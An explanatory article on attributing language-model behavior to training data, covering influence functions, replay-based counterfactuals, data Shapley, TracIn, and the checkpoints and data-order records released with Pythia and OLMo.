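# Attributing a Model's Behavior to Training Data Using Records of the Training Run

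## What it means to attribute behavior to training data

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior. When a language model recites a poem, gets a date wrong or refuses a request, the immediate cause is its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training produced those numbers by processing a large body of text, the corpus. Attribution traces the behavior back to that text. Engineers use it to look for mislabeled or maliciously planted examples, and it interests copyright holders because it might show whose work a model draws on.

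Some attribution methods need only the finished weights and the corpus, while others depend on records of the training run. A training run is one execution of training, with its own starting weights, data order and settings. The most common record is the checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved part-way through. Another is the data order, a list of which text was in which batch at which step. Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models, come with such records.

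### A single training step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

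At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on them. The gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest version of this procedure, the update is

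$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $z$ for one example in it, $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on that example, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate at that step.

Attribution also requires expressing the behavior under study as a number, usually the loss on a test example, such as a sentence whose ending the model gets right. An influence score estimates how much one training example raised or lowered this loss. Conventions differ on the sign; here a positive score means that the test loss would have been higher without the training example.

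Under SGD each example in the batch adds its own separate push to the weights, which makes the bookkeeping fairly easy. Language models, however, mostly train with AdamW, an optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from the earlier Adam. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the whole batch. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the update is

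$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t \, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \epsilon}$$

$m$ averages past gradients and $v$ averages their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the influence of old gradients decays, $\lambda$ shrinks the weights a little at every step, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The optimizer state consists of $m$ and $v$.

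With Loshchilov and Hutter's default values, 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient's share in $m$ halves about every seven steps, and its share in $v$ about every 700. So an example keeps changing the weights after its batch has passed. It also changes the size of the updates from other examples, because its gradient is part of the $v$ in the denominator. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies these two effects as the reason attribution formulas derived for SGD go wrong on models trained with AdamW. They also mean that replaying a run exactly from the middle requires the optimizer state as well as the weights.

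### Text that supports an answer and text that caused it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution" in research on language models. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports what the model wrote, while contributive attribution finds the training data that led the model to write it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, an astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the page was not in the training data.

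Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's training data. They warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer or as a citation for it. A training text can affect an answer even if it has nothing to do with the answer's subject, and Worledge and colleagues point out that contributive methods flag such texts. These texts are useless for checking a fact but may help explain the model.

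### Three counterfactual questions

Even within contributive attribution, the question "how much did this example contribute?" is incomplete until we specify what to compare the actual model with. Three versions of the question matter for what follows.

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's behavior if the example were removed and the model retrained. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines it as the test loss of a model trained without the example minus the test loss of a model trained on all the data. Measuring it for each of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs. Neural networks need even more, because two runs on identical data end with different weights if their random starting weights or data orders differ, and this variation can obscure the effect of one document. Averaging over many retraining runs reduces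 this problem, but the average describes the training procedure rather than the particular model that was deployed.

Suppose a training run is repeated with the same starting weights, batches and learning rates, except that one example is left out of a single update. The resulting change in the final test loss is the example's run-specific leave-one-out effect. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) introduced a slightly different version, which leaves the example out of every step where it would have occurred. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) narrowed this to one step. The two versions are the same for a text that appears only once in training, and large language models often make just one pass through their data.

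**What share of the loss reduction is due to the example?** This definition divides the loss reduction among the training examples instead of removing one of them. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team. Each member's share is the average amount it adds to the gain, taken over all the groups it could join. Applying the rule to a whole training set requires retraining the model on every subset of the data, which is infeasible for all but very small datasets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to single steps instead. The method divides the change in test loss at each step among the examples in that step's batch, then adds up each example's shares over the run. If a fall in loss counts as a gain, the shares of all examples sum to the total reduction in test loss over the run, which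 is not true of either leave-one-out effect.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole data mixture as distinct counterfactuals. An estimate of the effect of one does not justify a claim about the effect of another.

### A document that appears twice

Duplicates are common in web text, and they make the three answers differ. In an invented run, one document appears in the first batch and again in the last. The test example is a passage from that document, and no other document helps the model predict it. The loss on the passage is 5 before training, and any update that includes the document lowers it to 1. Between the first and last batches, the model gradually forgets the passage, and the loss rises steadily by 3 points. In the actual run, the loss therefore drops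 from 5 to 1 at the first update, rises to 4, and drops to 1 again at the last.

| Measurement | Copy in the first batch | Copy in the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy, retrain many times in random order | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop the copy from its step, replay the rest | 0 | 3 |
| Loss reduction earned during the run | 4 | 3 |

The values in the top row come from averaging. With both copies in the corpus, the model last trains on the document two-thirds of the way through on average and ends with a loss of 2. With either copy removed, it trains on the document halfway through on average and ends with a loss of 2.5.

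Removing the first copy and replaying the run leaves the final loss unchanged, because the last batch fully makes up for its absence. Yet the first copy receives the largest credit, 4 points, because the loss fell by 4 when the model first trained on the document. The documents in between share a debit of 3 for the forgetting, which brings the total to 4, equal to the drop in loss from 5 to 1.

All of these numbers are correct. The top row is the relevant one for a publisher who wants to know whether withdrawing one copy would have mattered. The replay is more relevant for a developer who wants to know why this particular model learned the passage, but it too can mislead, because the first copy's zero depends entirely on the second copy being there.

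Without forgetting, removing either copy would have no effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of redundant data, in which every leave-one-out score is zero while the Shapley value over retrained models splits the credit evenly. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) treats these zero scores as a fairness problem, because two owners of nearly identical works could both receive no royalty even though the model depends on having at least one of the works.

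Duplicates in real training data are often inexact, but near-duplicates behave much like exact ones. Wang and colleagues, in their work on temporal dependence, give the example of a text about quantum computing that appears early in training. Its effect on the final model shrinks if many similar texts follow, but lasts if it remains one of the few on the subject.

### The influence function

Since retraining for every example is out of reach, researchers looked for a formula that predicts the result. The best known is the influence function, an old tool of robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, where a positive score means that the training example helped, it reads

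$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(\theta^*, z), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2 L(\theta^*, z_i)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the test example, $\theta^*$ are the final weights, and $L$ is the loss. The two outer terms are the gradients of the loss on the test example and on the training example, and $\top$ transposes the first so that the product is a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, averaged over all $n$ training examples. It describes the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from $\theta^*$ in each direction.

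The derivation slightly changes the weight of $z$ in the training loss and calculates how far the minimum shifts. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient of the loss on $z$ into this shift in the model's parameters. For a gradient of a given size, the shift is much smaller in directions where the training loss curves sharply than in flat ones. Moving the parameters in a sharply curved direction would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the test gradient converts the shift into a change in test loss. Deleting $z$ lowers its weight by $1/n$, so the predicted rise in test loss is $I(z,z')/n$.

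The influence function can be a close approximation, as in a model whose only weight estimates the average of 100 data points, with half the squared error as the loss. Deleting one point moves the estimate by 1/99 of the distance between the average and that point, while the influence function gives 1/100 of that distance.

That example satisfies Koh and Liang's starting assumptions that the training loss is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point and that training has reached it. The history of the run is then irrelevant, because every route ends at the same weights. The formula therefore normally uses gradients and curvature at the final weights only. As a result, two copies of a document get identical scores wherever they appear in the data order, so the formula cannot reproduce the 0 and the 3 in the table above.

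Neural networks don't have a bowl-shaped loss, and their training usually stops before the loss has settled. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions often match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks, and match a different quantity better. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion times a billion entries, so every practical version of the method replaces it with an approximation.

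### Three levels of access

Which of these quantities someone can estimate depends on what they have access to. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations, all of which assume access to the training data.

In the most favorable case, the investigator can rerun the training procedure. They can then, in principle, remove examples and retrain, which attributes the behavior of the procedure rather than that of a particular run. Without the original starting weights and data order, however, they can't replay the original run, so they can't determine the effect of dropping an example from one of its steps.

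An investigator who cannot rerun training may still have checkpoints or saved gradients, along with details such as the learning rates. The investigator can then trace an example's effect along the path the weights actually took. Wei and colleagues describe the object of attribution in this case as the training trajectory. How much of it the investigator can recover depends on how many checkpoints exist and whether the data order is still known.

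In the last situation, which is the usual one for models that anybody can download, only the final weights are available. Wei and colleagues argue that the question must then change from how much an example contributed to how sensitive the model is to it, because nobody can go back and observe what the example did during training. They propose measuring this sensitivity by training the final model a little further on the full data, doing the same with one example left out, and comparing the test losses. The comparison cancels out the effect of the extra training itself, and averaging over many random data orders removes the effect of any particular order. They show that influence functions, and simpler scores that compare gradients at the final weights, approximate this experiment.

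Sensitivity and contribution can differ greatly. If a model has learned a document so thoroughly that its loss on that document is close to zero, the document's gradient is also close to zero. A short period of further training then produces nearly the same model with or without the document, even if the model could have learned the passage only from that document.

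## What the Pythia and OLMo releases contain

Researchers can trace an example's effect through training only if someone saved the model's weights at points during the run. Pythia and OLMo are the best-known releases that include these intermediate weights, and much of the public research on how language models change during training uses one or the other.

### Pythia

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built Pythia for this kind of research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. EleutherAI later added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters.

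At every step the model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens. A run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. All models trained on the same version of the Pile saw the same sequences in the same order, and a script rebuilds the exact contents of any batch. If a behavior appears between steps 65,000 and 66,000, a researcher can list the 1,024,000 sequences the model trained on in between.

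The training software makes these sequences by shuffling the documents, joining them end to end and cutting the result into equal pieces. One sequence may therefore contain the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling, and its influence score combines the influence of both texts.

The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models never train on some of it. The version without near-duplicates has only 207 billion, and models trained on it go through it about one and a half times. These models train on nearly half of the sequences twice, and leaving one of those sequences out of a single step is a different experiment from leaving it out of the whole run.

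One run per model size cannot show which results depend on chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 runs, using nine new random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and here it determines the starting weights and the data order. Each run has the usual 154 checkpoints, for a total of about 7,000. Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but the runs often chose different answers to the same multiple-choice question. Their agreement settled at around 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An explanation of why one run answers a question correctly may therefore not apply to another run on the same corpus.

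EleutherAI also released 160-million-parameter runs in which only the data seed or only the weight seed differs from the original. A new data seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order, because the text is shuffled before it is cut into sequences. Researchers who want to compare a text's effect across data orders therefore have to match passages instead of sequences.

### OLMo

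The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released the first OLMo models in 2024 and has since published larger ones trained on far more text than Pythia was. OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining uses mostly web text, and a shorter stage called midtraining then uses selected high-quality data. The step and token counts for the three smaller models come from AI2's *OLMo* code repository.

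| Model | Pretraining steps | Tokens | Tokens per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 143,000 | 300 billion | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1,907,359 | 4,001 billion | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 928,646 | 3,896 billion | 4.2 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 596,057 | 5,001 billion | 8.4 billion |

AI2 says its OLMo 2 checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart. The 13B model's batches are four times as large as Pythia's, so the same spacing covers four times as much text. On Hugging Face, the checkpoints from early in the 1B run are much further apart, so AI2 published a separate set with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps. AI2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* card lists only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as present in both sets.

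The separate set comes from a rerun that AI2 started from the same initial weights after the original run had finished. AI2 warns that the two runs are not identical. A finding about when a skill appears probably holds for both, but the effect of one sequence at step 5,000 of the rerun may not match its effect in the official model.

Midtraining also complicates attribution, because no single sequence of updates leads to the released 7B and 13B weights. AI2 midtrained the 7B model three times from the same checkpoint, on 50 billion tokens in three different orders, and averaged the final weights. The 13B model is an average of four such runs. Removing an example that occurs in all three 7B runs shifts the averaged weights by the mean of the shifts in each run, so attribution has to trace the example through all three. The 1B model is simpler to study because AI2 kept one of its three midtraining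 runs instead of averaging them.

OLMo 3 has 7B and 32B versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. A third stage, of 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger, prepares the model for long documents. The release includes intermediate checkpoints for every stage, the text used in each, and the larger pools that text came from. There are again few checkpoints from the start of pretraining. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models begin to learn word forms such as plurals within the first 100 million tokens. They could not check this in OLMo 3 because it has no public checkpoints that early, whereas Pythia has seven in that range. Even Pythia's checkpoints are too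 far apart for some purposes, and Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have published a denser set in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*.

AI2 also releases the data and the resulting models for each stage of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Its *OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct* repository has a checkpoint for every 20 steps of OLMo 2 1B's reinforcement learning.

### What is lost without each record

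| Record | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| Intermediate weights | What was an example's gradient when the model trained on it? |
| Data order | Which text did the model see between two checkpoints? |
| Tokenized corpus | Was this passage in the training data at all? |
| Optimizer state | How would the next update have moved each weight? |
| Learning-rate schedule | How much did a gradient at step 1,000 count, compared with one at step 100,000? |
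| Training code | Exactly which loss and update rule did the run use? |
| Seeds | Would another run on the same data have turned out the same? |
| Software and hardware versions | Do two replays differ because of the experiment or because of rounding? |

A run can be replayed without the weight seed if the step 0 checkpoint is available, and without the data seed if the list of batches is available. No other record can replace the corpus, because the data order is only a list of positions in it.

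Weights and data order are much more useful together than apart. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far individual training sequences moved Pythia toward its final weights, using 1,000 sequences from the data the model saw between each pair of checkpoints. Literary texts contributed more to this movement early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later. With checkpoints alone, the researchers could have measured how far the weights moved but not which texts had moved them.

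The corpus also matters for studying post-training. When reinforcement learning raises a model's score on a mathematics benchmark, the model may have become better at mathematics, or it may have seen the benchmark's questions in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most such experiments start from models whose earlier training data is secret, which makes the second explanation hard to rule out. They released a version of OLMo 3 for these experiments and filtered its reinforcement learning data to remove any overlap with the earlier stages.

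### Restarting a run and changing one thing

A researcher with the weights, the optimizer state and the data order can resume training from a checkpoint. The program loads the weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps, sets the step counter so that the learning rate continues from the right point, and reads the next batch in the recorded order. If nothing else differs, the resumed run repeats the original. The researcher can also delete a document or rewrite a batch, train to the end, and compare the result with a run that lacks the change.

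Biderman and colleagues did this in the Pythia paper to study gender bias. They resumed training four models from step 133,000, 21 billion tokens before the end. The models saw the same data as before, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations to stereotypical pronouns, all four became less stereotyped, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, came to favor the less stereotypical answer. Comparing two models trained on different corpora could not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because the corpora would have differed in many other ways.

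A restarted run doesn't have to reproduce the original. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes two midtraining runs that start from a released OLMo 2 1B checkpoint and use different optimizers. Both use shorter sequences than AI2 did, to fit the available hardware. The comparison is still fair, but it applies to these two new runs and not to the run that produced AI2's model.

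The same reasoning applies when the optimizer state is missing and Adam's averages have to restart from zero. With the OLMo 2 setting of 0.95 for $\beta_2$, an old gradient's share in the average of squares halves about every 14 steps, so after a hundred steps the restart has little direct effect on the averages. By then, though, the weights have moved onto a slightly different path. Starting both runs from zero averages keeps the comparison fair, but it measures the effect in a run that differs from the original training run.

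EleutherAI has published Pythia training files that include the optimizer state, such as *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*. Pythia Paths, an unofficial set of notes on the release, treats exact continuation from these files as unproven until somebody replays a single step and gets the same loss and weights. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and these differences grow over thousands of steps. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* found that how many portions the software split each batch into affected the match with the original more than the type of GPU or the software versions did.

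Rounding hardly matters for an intervention as large as swapping pronouns in 21 billion tokens. But the effect of removing one document may be smaller than the difference between two replays of the same data, so measuring it takes several restarts with the document and several without.

The effects of even large interventions can vary between restarts. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the preference tuning of OLMo 2 1B with 60,000 extra pairs of replies, which rewarded the model for answering in African American English or Singlish. Their measure is 0 if the model ignores the user's dialect and 1 if its replies differ from standard English as much as the user's requests do. On dialect features absent from the extra pairs, the score rose in all four training runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. The first run alone would have overestimated the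 average gain by a factor of two.

### What the records cost to store

A weight in 16-bit format takes two bytes, so a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. That is enough for running the model and computing gradients. Resuming training takes more. Most updates are tiny compared with the weights they change, and 16-bit rounding would erase many of them, so training programs usually keep a 32-bit master copy. Adam's two averages are normally 32-bit as well:

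$$7 \times 10^9 \times (4 + 4 + 4)\ \text{bytes} = 84\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the OLMo 2 7B run would produce about 930 checkpoints. These would take up 13 terabytes as 16-bit weights alone, or 78 terabytes with everything needed to restart training. Saving the full state at every step would take 78 petabytes, so methods that need information from every step have to compute it during training. Published files can be larger than an estimate based on 16-bit weights. AI2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B* repository, for example, takes up 5.95 gigabytes, the size of about 1.5 billion weights at four bytes each.

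The data order takes up much less space. The 7B run used roughly 950 million sequences, so storing an eight-byte number for each takes less than 8 gigabytes, about half the size of one 16-bit checkpoint. The pretraining text takes up nearly 16 terabytes at four bytes per token. Two bytes per token would not be enough, because OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

Keeping these records costs little compared with training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that OLMo 3 32B cost $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. A thousand full checkpoints of that model would take up 384 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $7,700 a month at $20 per terabyte, an assumed but typical monthly price.

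### Missing and mislabeled records

Pythia's weakest point is its corpus, the Pile. The Pile includes Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate library. In 2023 the site that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Authors have also sued several AI companies for using it. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* card refers readers to the Pile's official website or a community mirror.

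The PolyPythias depend on the Pile too. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a release of tokenized, shuffled data for each seed, but on the *pythia-410m-seed8* card, EleutherAI tells users to download and tokenize the Pile themselves, then apply the index files for their chosen seed. Those files are useless without the Pile, and they would not work with a copy that lacks the disputed books, because removing documents changes where the sequences begin and end.

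Labels can also be wrong. The person who tried to reproduce Pythia 2.8B concluded that the model labeled as trained on the deduplicated Pile had most likely seen the standard one. If so, tracing that model's behavior using the documented data order would match checkpoints with text the model had not seen at those steps. According to Pythia Paths, the 14M and 31M models labeled as standard until early 2026 had been trained on deduplicated text. Van der Wal and colleagues used those models as the baseline for comparing seeds, so some of the disagreement between runs at these two sizes may come from the data. Pythia Paths also reports that the 6.9B and 12B models started from a different kind of random initialization than the smaller ones, which complicates comparisons across sizes.

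### Other open runs, and why they are few

Several other groups publish more than final weights. The LLM360 project released 360 checkpoints of its 7B model Amber. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites Amber as the basis of earlier work on how models develop. Ettinger and colleagues also count LLM360's later K2-V2, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open. K2-V2 and Apertus have 70-billion-parameter versions, more than twice the size of the largest OLMo. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, has separate public checkpoints for its post-training stages. For pretraining, Pythia still has the advantage of many model sizes trained on the same data in the same order. The MultiBERTs, 25 runs of an older kind of language model, cover more seeds than the PolyPythias do at any one size, but only five of those runs have intermediate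 checkpoints, as van der Wal and colleagues point out.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the field needs more research of the kind these releases allow. They object to the habit of correcting a finished model's behavior without asking how the model acquired it. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew chief executives mostly as white men, the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model. Biderman and Khan's group would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. So far, researchers can predict the loss well but anything else much less well.

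Their most persuasive example concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of object. Later experiments showed that these neurons, which had looked like meaningful parts of the network, made it perform worse. A study of training identified them as leftovers from its early phase, which nothing in the final weights alone had indicated.

The paper also answers several objections. To the objection that trial and error is enough because it keeps producing better systems, the paper replies that this success gives little warning of the next failure. To the objection that training is too complex or too random for theory, it cites thermodynamics and genetics, which describe random processes well. It accepts that safety teams can't wait for a complete science and must patch models now. These arguments support studying training runs, but a company can do that privately with its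 own checkpoints. The separate reason to publish checkpoints is that outsiders can then check the results, and researchers who cannot afford their own run can take part.

Developers have commercial and legal reasons not to publish training records, and these matter more than the cost of storage. The data mixture is part of what a competitor would like to copy. Authors can search a public corpus for their own books, and the data order would show how many times a model trained on each. Even records kept inside the company carry some risk, since a court can order their disclosure.

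## TracIn: adding up an example's effect at each step

TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence", is the simplest attribution method that uses saved checkpoints. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020; usually cited in later work as Pruthi et al.) starts from the fact that a model's loss on a test example changes only when a training step changes the weights. If each step uses one training example, the change in test loss at that step can be attributed to that example.

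### The ideal score

Write $z$ for the training example, $z'$ for the test example, $\theta_t$ for the weights before step $t$, and $z_t$ for the example used at that step. The ideal score adds up the drops in test loss at every step that used $z$:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z')\big]$$

Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

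The scores of all training examples sum to the total reduction in test loss over the run. To prove this, note that every step belongs to exactly one example. Adding the scores of all examples therefore means adding the loss changes of all $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\ell(\theta_t, z') - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z')\big] = \ell(\theta_0, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z')$$

Each loss between the first and the last appears twice, subtracted as the loss after one step and added as the loss before the next, so the two cancel.

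The ideal score, like the bottom row of the duplicate-document table, measures how much an example reduced the loss during the run. As Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence*, measuring it this way gives the credit to whichever example comes first when several teach the same thing.

The ideal score is also impractical, because somebody would have to choose the test example before training and record its loss after every step. Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect on the loss among its examples.

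### The first-order approximation

Both problems become easier if each step is small. The change in test loss is then close to the test gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}, z') \approx \ell(\theta_t, z') + \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

Under SGD with one example per step, the change in the weights is $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$. Substituting this gives the score that Garima and colleagues call TracIn:

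$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$.

A model with a single weight $w$ is small enough to check by hand. Its loss on a point $z$ is $(w - z)^2/2$, so the gradient is $w - z$. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The model trains on the point 1 and then on the point −1, and the test point is 1.

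At the first step, the gradient is −1 for both the training point and the test point. The weight moves to 0.1, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405. At the second step, the training gradient is 1.1 and the test gradient is −0.9. The weight moves to −0.01, and the test loss rises to 0.510.

| Training point | Weight before | Weight after | True drop in test loss | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
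| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| −1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.105 | −0.099 |

Each first-order score is within about 6% of the true value, but their sum has the wrong sign. The scores add up to a fall of 0.001 in the test loss, which actually rose by 0.010 over the run. Because the loss curves upward, the approximation underestimates the test loss at both steps, and the errors add up.

Garima and colleagues compared the approximation with actual changes in loss in a handwritten-digit classifier with 240,000 weights. The correlation was 0.978 across individual steps and 100 test images, but a high correlation does not rule out a small error that is always in the same direction.

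The example also shows that a score depends on the data order. If the model trains on −1 first, the true drop from the point 1 is 0.115 instead of 0.095, because the weight is then further from the test point and the gradient is larger.

For a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples whose gradients the training program averages, the weight change is a sum of separate pushes. Each example gets the part of the approximate loss change that comes from its own push:

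$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

If the program adds gradients instead, as in the earlier SGD formula, the $b$ drops out. If the points 1 and −1 form one batch at $w = 0$, their gradients cancel and the weight doesn't change. Splitting the loss change equally would give both points zero. TracIn gives them 0.05 and −0.05, because the first pulled the weight toward the test point and the second pulled it away. These scores equal the first-order version of in-run data Shapley.

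### Scoring at checkpoints

Even this version needs the weights at every step. TracInCP, the practical form, uses only saved checkpoints. With $k$ checkpoints, taken at steps $t_1$ to $t_k$, the score is

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z')$$

Garima and colleagues derive the sum by assuming that the model visits each training example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate, $\eta_i$, stays constant over that interval. The sum then has one term for each real visit, and the only substitution is that each term uses the weights at the end of the interval instead of those at the moment of the visit. A run with many epochs, or passes through the data, satisfies the first assumption if it saves a checkpoint after each epoch.

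TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, so it needs no record of which batch an example was in. It therefore gives identical copies of a document identical scores, whereas TracIn can give two copies scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey. Garima and colleagues see some advantage in ignoring the data order, since another run would use a different order. Ignoring it suits questions about the training procedure, but discards information relevant to questions about a particular run.

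### When the model sees each text once

The first assumption fails when a model makes a single pass through its data. A typical sequence in the standard Pythia run appears in only one batch, but summing over all 154 checkpoints gives it 154 terms, as though the model had trained on it 154 times.

In the one-weight model, TracInCP with a single checkpoint at the end gives the point 1 a score of 0.102, close to the true 0.095. Adding a second checkpoint between the two steps raises the score to 0.183, although the model still trained on the point only once.

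The extra terms can change the ranking of examples because they do not increase every score by the same factor. Suppose that Pythia trains on a legal document at step 100,000. Most of TracInCP's terms compare gradients at checkpoints from before the model saw the document, including some from when it was still learning basic grammar. Later terms may come from checkpoints where the model has memorized the document, so the document's gradient is close to zero. The sum property also fails, because the formula counts the whole corpus in every checkpoint interval, although each interval contains less than 1% of the sequences.

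Guu and colleagues call these terms hypothetical loss reductions, because the model probably trained on a different example at a given checkpoint. Garima and colleagues similarly offer a second reading of TracInCP, as an estimate of the effect an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. On that reading, even a document that was never in the corpus can have a score. Scoring such documents is a sensible way to look for useful new training data, but a high score is not evidence that the document contributed to the model.

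An experiment in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) has this mismatch. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model for one pass through four small datasets, which took 512 steps of two examples each, and computed TracIn scores from checkpoints 128 steps apart. The test questions asked which number follows a given one. For comparison, the researchers retrained without each dataset in turn. Retraining showed that the most influential dataset was the one with the same task and answers in digits, like the test. TracIn ranked it second, well behind a dataset with the same task but answers in words. It ranked both above the two datasets with an unrelated task. The experiment cannot show how much of the error came from counting visits that never happened.

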